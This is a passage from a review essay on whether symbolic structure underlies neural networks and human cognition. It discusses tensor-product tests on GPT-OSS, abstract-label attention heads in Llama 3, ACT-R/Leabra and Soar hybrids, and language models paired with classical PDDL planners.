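Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the traditional evidence no longer supports the algorithmic claim. People understand new combinations of familiar parts, such as sentences nobody has said before, and learn from a few examples. Psychologists took these abilities as signs of symbols, but neural networks now show them too. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67 percent of the sentences it wrote had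 a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data.

Neural networks were long poor at learning from a few examples. They do much better after meta-learning, in which researchers train them on a long series of small learning problems. Suppose each problem gives a few objects labelled "yes" or "no" and asks for the labels of others, and the label always depends on shape. The network then learns to use shape for new categories too, so a few examples are enough. In some experiments on combining rules, networks trained this way reproduced the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did.

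The argument is that if a network can do something without symbols, a person's ability to do it doesn't prove that she uses them. This assumes that the networks lack symbols. Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks succeed by implementing symbols, in which case their success would be evidence for symbols.

Griffiths and colleagues also emphasise that networks show these abilities only after training on products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. They conclude that symbols still help to describe the problem a mind solves, even if the mind solves it by other means. They acknowledge that language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on that little text are much less capable. This is a serious gap in any account of how children come to think, although children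 also learn from people who use symbols.

### Replacing a network's activity with a formula

A network represents a sentence or a list as a vector, a string of numbers that gives the activity of its units. McCoy and colleagues tested whether these vectors have the structure of Smolensky's tensor products, which multiply the pattern for each value by the pattern for its role and add up the results. For example, suppose a network has learned to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its first half turns the list into a vector, and its second half writes the reversed list from that vector. The test, which they call DISCOVER, goes as follows:

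1. *Guess the roles.* One guess is that a letter's role is its position counted from both ends of the list.
2. *Write the formula.* The predicted vector is *W*(*f*₁⊗*r*₁ + *f*₂⊗*r*₂ + …) + *b*. Each *f* is the pattern for a letter, each *r* is the pattern for its role, and ⊗ multiplies the two. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the total.
3. *Fit it.* A program adjusts the patterns, *W* and *b* until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's.
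4. *Swap it in.* The researchers give the formula's vector to the second half of the network and check whether it still writes the right list.

Ten networks trained to reverse lists still gave the right answer at least 99.98 percent of the time after the formula replaced the first half of each network. The same hypothesis about roles also worked for networks of four designs on three tasks.

The controls make it unlikely that the formula worked only because it had enough adjustable numbers to imitate anything. When McCoy and colleagues defined a letter's role by its neighbours, the formula had 729 roles instead of 21 and did worse. When they gave all letters the same role, it failed for networks that reversed lists but worked for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

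They then studied GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters that anyone can download. It solved sums and syllogisms, predicted the output of short computer programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced its vectors for every word in each problem, in all 25 layers. The roles were now specific to the task, such as "adjective that describes the object", and each word's vector also had to represent the words before it. GPT-OSS solved almost as many problems as it had with its own vectors, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

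### Changing one part

If a vector is a sum of parts, one part can be replaced with another. Let the dog be (1, 2), the cat (3, 1), the chaser role (0.6, 0.8) and the chased role (0.8, −0.6). "Dog chases cat" is then (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 1.0), and the cat's part of it is (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6). If a horse is (2, 2), its part in the same role is (1.6, −1.2, 1.6, −1.2). Subtracting the cat's part and adding the horse's changes all four numbers and gives (2.2, −0.4, 2.8, 0.4), which is exactly the pattern for "dog chases horse".

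McCoy and colleagues made edits of this sort inside GPT-OSS and checked whether it answered as if the problem itself had changed:

| Edit | Example | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | "change" becomes "alter" | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | from list x to list y | 95.0% |
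| Move an adjective from object to subject | "the clever spy" instead of "the clever poet" | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | | 90.3% |

Most of the edits in the table did better than the average, so some edits not in the table must have done noticeably worse. Even so, the edits are much stronger evidence than the replacement test, because they show that GPT-OSS uses the parts separately. Editing a word's vector was usually enough to change which word filled a role. To move a word to another role, the researchers also had to edit the vectors of other words, so the model spreads information about structure across the sentence.

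They also fitted the formula with some combinations left out, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on those. If a network stored "C in third place" as a single item unrelated to the others, the formula would have no basis for predicting it. With three such combinations in a list, guessing would be right one time in six. The formula did clearly better than guessing for nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

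### How far the formula goes

The researchers had to guess the roles, and they chose tasks that made this easy. A good fit shows that the formula contains everything the network needs, but the formula may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. The formula describes the finished vectors, not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. This is a large omission for deliberate thought, since a theory of planning has to explain the steps as well as how the mind represents each intermediate result.

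In earlier studies, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network with general patterns for subject and object should not have this problem. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop these patterns only for the combinations of words and roles in its training data.

They think their results support limitivism, partly because their edits usually worked but sometimes failed. That is weak evidence, since a slightly wrong guess about the roles would also make some edits fail. A more persuasive result came from a separate network, which they trained to reconstruct a whole sentence from the vector that a language model produces for the full stop at the end. For complicated sentences, it was right 71 percent of the time with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 percent of the time with the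 formula's version of those vectors. The network had trained only on the real vectors, so it had evidently learned to rely on a structure that they contain in a noisy form. This doesn't prove that GPT-OSS itself reads full stops in this way.

### Variables inside a language model

A language model's attention heads are parts that look back over the text and carry information from one position to another. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the heads of Llama 3, in its version with 70 billion parameters, on a task like this one:

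lamp river lamp / coin apple coin / door grass …

The answer is "door", because in each example the third word repeats the first. In other problems, the third word repeats the second. The words are random, so a model can only succeed by using the pattern, as infants seem to do with repeated syllables. Llama 3 answered correctly 95 percent of the time.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads. In the early layers, some heads look back from the third word of each example to the word it repeats, and label the third word by its role in the pattern, "same as the first". In the middle layers, heads compare these labels across the examples and predict that the missing word will have the same one. In later layers, heads look up the word that the label refers to, "door". To test this account, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the third word was the same but had a different role.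 When they copied the activity of a labelling head from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the pattern in the prompt they had copied from. When they switched off the most important heads of any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

The labels aren't perfectly abstract, because they keep some trace of the particular word. Yang and colleagues think this may be why language models, like people, reason less well about unfamiliar material. They see their result as support for both sides of the old dispute, because the network had no built-in symbols but seems to have needed some.

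Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on a similar task to find out when such labels appear (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). They replaced the network's typical activity for one role at the third word with its typical activity for the other role, then counted how often the network gave the other pattern's answer. A network that uses abstract labels should give that answer nearly every time.

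| What they varied | Narrow training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training problems | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Different words | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Different rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

When the networks with 100 words and two rules first solved new problems correctly, they had hardly any abstract labels. Other networks learned which words usually came in which role, and failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. So a network can score highly on a rule task without having learned the rule. With much longer training, some of the networks that had started without labels developed them.

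The design of the network mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention heads used the labels in all five training runs. The networks of the 1980s were also fairly plain, so part of their trouble may have been narrow training rather than their design, which Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed. But the plain network trained on five million problems, far more than anyone could have used in the 1980s.

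Li and Webb's networks developed the labelling stage but not the other two, and they applied the rule to new words differently from Llama 3. If two artificial networks can do such a simple task differently, Llama 3's method is weak evidence about how the brain does it.

Griffiths and colleagues warn that such mechanisms are often brittle. Other researchers found a set of heads that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The set stops working after small changes to the grammar, although many of its heads also serve other tasks. Similarly, the heads that label words in three-word patterns may not do so in ordinary reasoning. These heads do something like what Newell meant by a symbol, because the label gives access to a word stored elsewhere in the text. But none of these experiments tested whether a model uses such labels to choose the next move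 in a plan. McCoy and Webb also wrote the paper with Griffiths and two others, so independent groups have yet to test much of this evidence.

### A network for seeing and rules for control

Other researchers keep explicit symbols and connect them to a network. ACT-R couldn't recognise an object in a raw image. O'Reilly's neural architecture, Leabra, could recognise objects, but no Leabra model had controlled a search lasting several minutes. In *SAL*, Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008) replaced ACT-R's visual module with a Leabra network. When an operator typed "find armor", the combined system walked through the rooms of a video game, looked at each object until it recognised the armour, and picked it up.

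This was a demonstration, and Jilk and colleagues give no success rates. They also supplied a list of places to go and trained the network to name each kind of object. A later model joined the two parts more closely to explain the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss a second target that appears soon after the first. Unlike earlier symbolic and neural models, it also reproduced the finding that people miss fewer second targets when they exert less control.

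In SAL, rules control the order of events, and networks handle perception and memory. Jilk and colleagues argue that explicit steps are easier to direct, that a system can remember and examine them when it gets stuck, and that a rule-based system learns a sequence more efficiently than a network does. Networks process much information at once, and their performance declines gradually when the information is poor. Jilk and O'Reilly worked for a company that stood to benefit from funding for SAL, which is a reason for some caution about its promise.

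Jilk and colleagues also think that ACT-R and Leabra can both be right about one brain, just as water consists of molecules but predicting its waves requires a theory of waves. The comparison is fair if ACT-R predicts as well as a theory of waves does, and for human timing it often does. Neither ACT-R nor Leabra explained how symbols arise, but the experiments on varied training suggest part of an answer, at least for artificial networks.

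### Soar agents that consult a language model

Soar's builders have always had to write down much of what an agent knows. A language model has a lot of general knowledge but makes mistakes, so the two could complement each other. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a robot built around a Soar agent. The language model translates a person's words into symbols the agent can use, answers common-sense questions, and turns the agent's symbols back into words. The agent checks each reply against what it knows about its surroundings. For example, an agent that knows there is no fridge in the room can reject the model's suggestion to look in one.

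So far this is mostly a plan, because the project had done little to connect a language model to this agent, though its developers had worked on other agents that gather knowledge from language models. The proposal also has a weakness, because the agent can catch only mistakes that conflict with what it already knows, and it lacks the general knowledge it would ask the language model for.

Some Soar agents learn words from a person. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), an agent learns from a teacher that "red" goes with the symbol it uses for a certain colour, and stores the link in its memory for facts. It can then retrieve the colour from the word or the word from the colour. If the link is wrong, a person can find that entry and correct it, which is hard to do with the weights of a language model.

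### Language models that write the problem for a planner

Researchers have made more measurements of systems that pair a language model with a classical planner. The language model reads a request in ordinary words and writes the objects, starting facts and goal in the planner's notation. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), this approach is attractive because it separates understanding the request from solving the problem.

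Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters to do the translation. If the planner couldn't read or solve the result, the system passed the error report back to the model, which could revise the file up to five times. They compared this system with much larger models that had to write the plan themselves. The table shows the share of problems solved:

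| System | Logistics | Zenotravel | Blocksworld with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, alone | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6, alone | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, alone | 56.8% | 98.9% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5, alone | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Small Llama with planner | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the planner does the searching for their model. Their model had also trained on other problems from Logistics and Zenotravel, though not on Blocksworld. The larger models' low scores may partly reflect their prompts, since GPT-5 did better on much larger disguised Blocksworld tasks in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The table is still good evidence that a planner can make up for a small model's weakness at search.

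Most of Llama's gain came from training. Of the Llama files that the planner could read, it could solve 9.7 percent before training and 80.1 percent after. Revising files in response to error reports raised this only to 80.7 percent. The same training lowered GPT-OSS's rate from 37.5 to 29.7 percent, and revisions only brought it back to its original rate. Problems with more objects were harder, and at 40 objects the system with revisions succeeded about 42 percent of the time.

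The error reports are more useful in other systems. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that a method that let the model revise its files without an outside check failed to produce valid notation for 49 percent of the problems. It also reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, asking the model directly for the plan worked better than every translation method except PDDLCoder itself, though the ranking differed for some other models.

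A planner's guarantee covers only the file it receives. Suppose someone asks for a package to go from Paris to London. If the language model leaves the road between the two cities out of the file, the planner finds no plan, and the error report can help the model add it. If the model writes Lyon instead of London, the planner returns a valid plan for the wrong delivery, and no error reveals the mistake. The benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used makes such mistakes less likely, because a program generated each description from the correct file. Real requests leave out what people take for granted, so translating them is harder.

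If the file is correct, however, the planner's answer is certain to work, and the search usually takes little computation. A person can read the file before anyone acts on it. The planner can also reproduce its plan from the same file, while a language model may give different answers to the same question. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with a planner in five domains, found the models strong but inconsistent, and recommended combining the two. The best models have since caught up with planners on many formal tasks, but they still use more computation and cannot guarantee that a plan will work. None of this makes the combined system a better account of how people plan, since people don't search thousands of positions in their heads.

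Rosie, a Soar agent that learns games from a teacher, is closer than a language model to the way people learn from a single instruction. It turns one lesson into rules that it keeps. A language model can also follow a new instruction immediately, but only while the instruction remains in the text it is processing. After that, someone has to train the model further or store the instruction elsewhere and supply it again. Temporary text is enough for an instruction like "now sort by shape", which matters only until the experiment ends. But someone who learns a card game on Monday can usually still play it on Tuesday, so the lesson must have changed something more lasting than the contents of her working memory.
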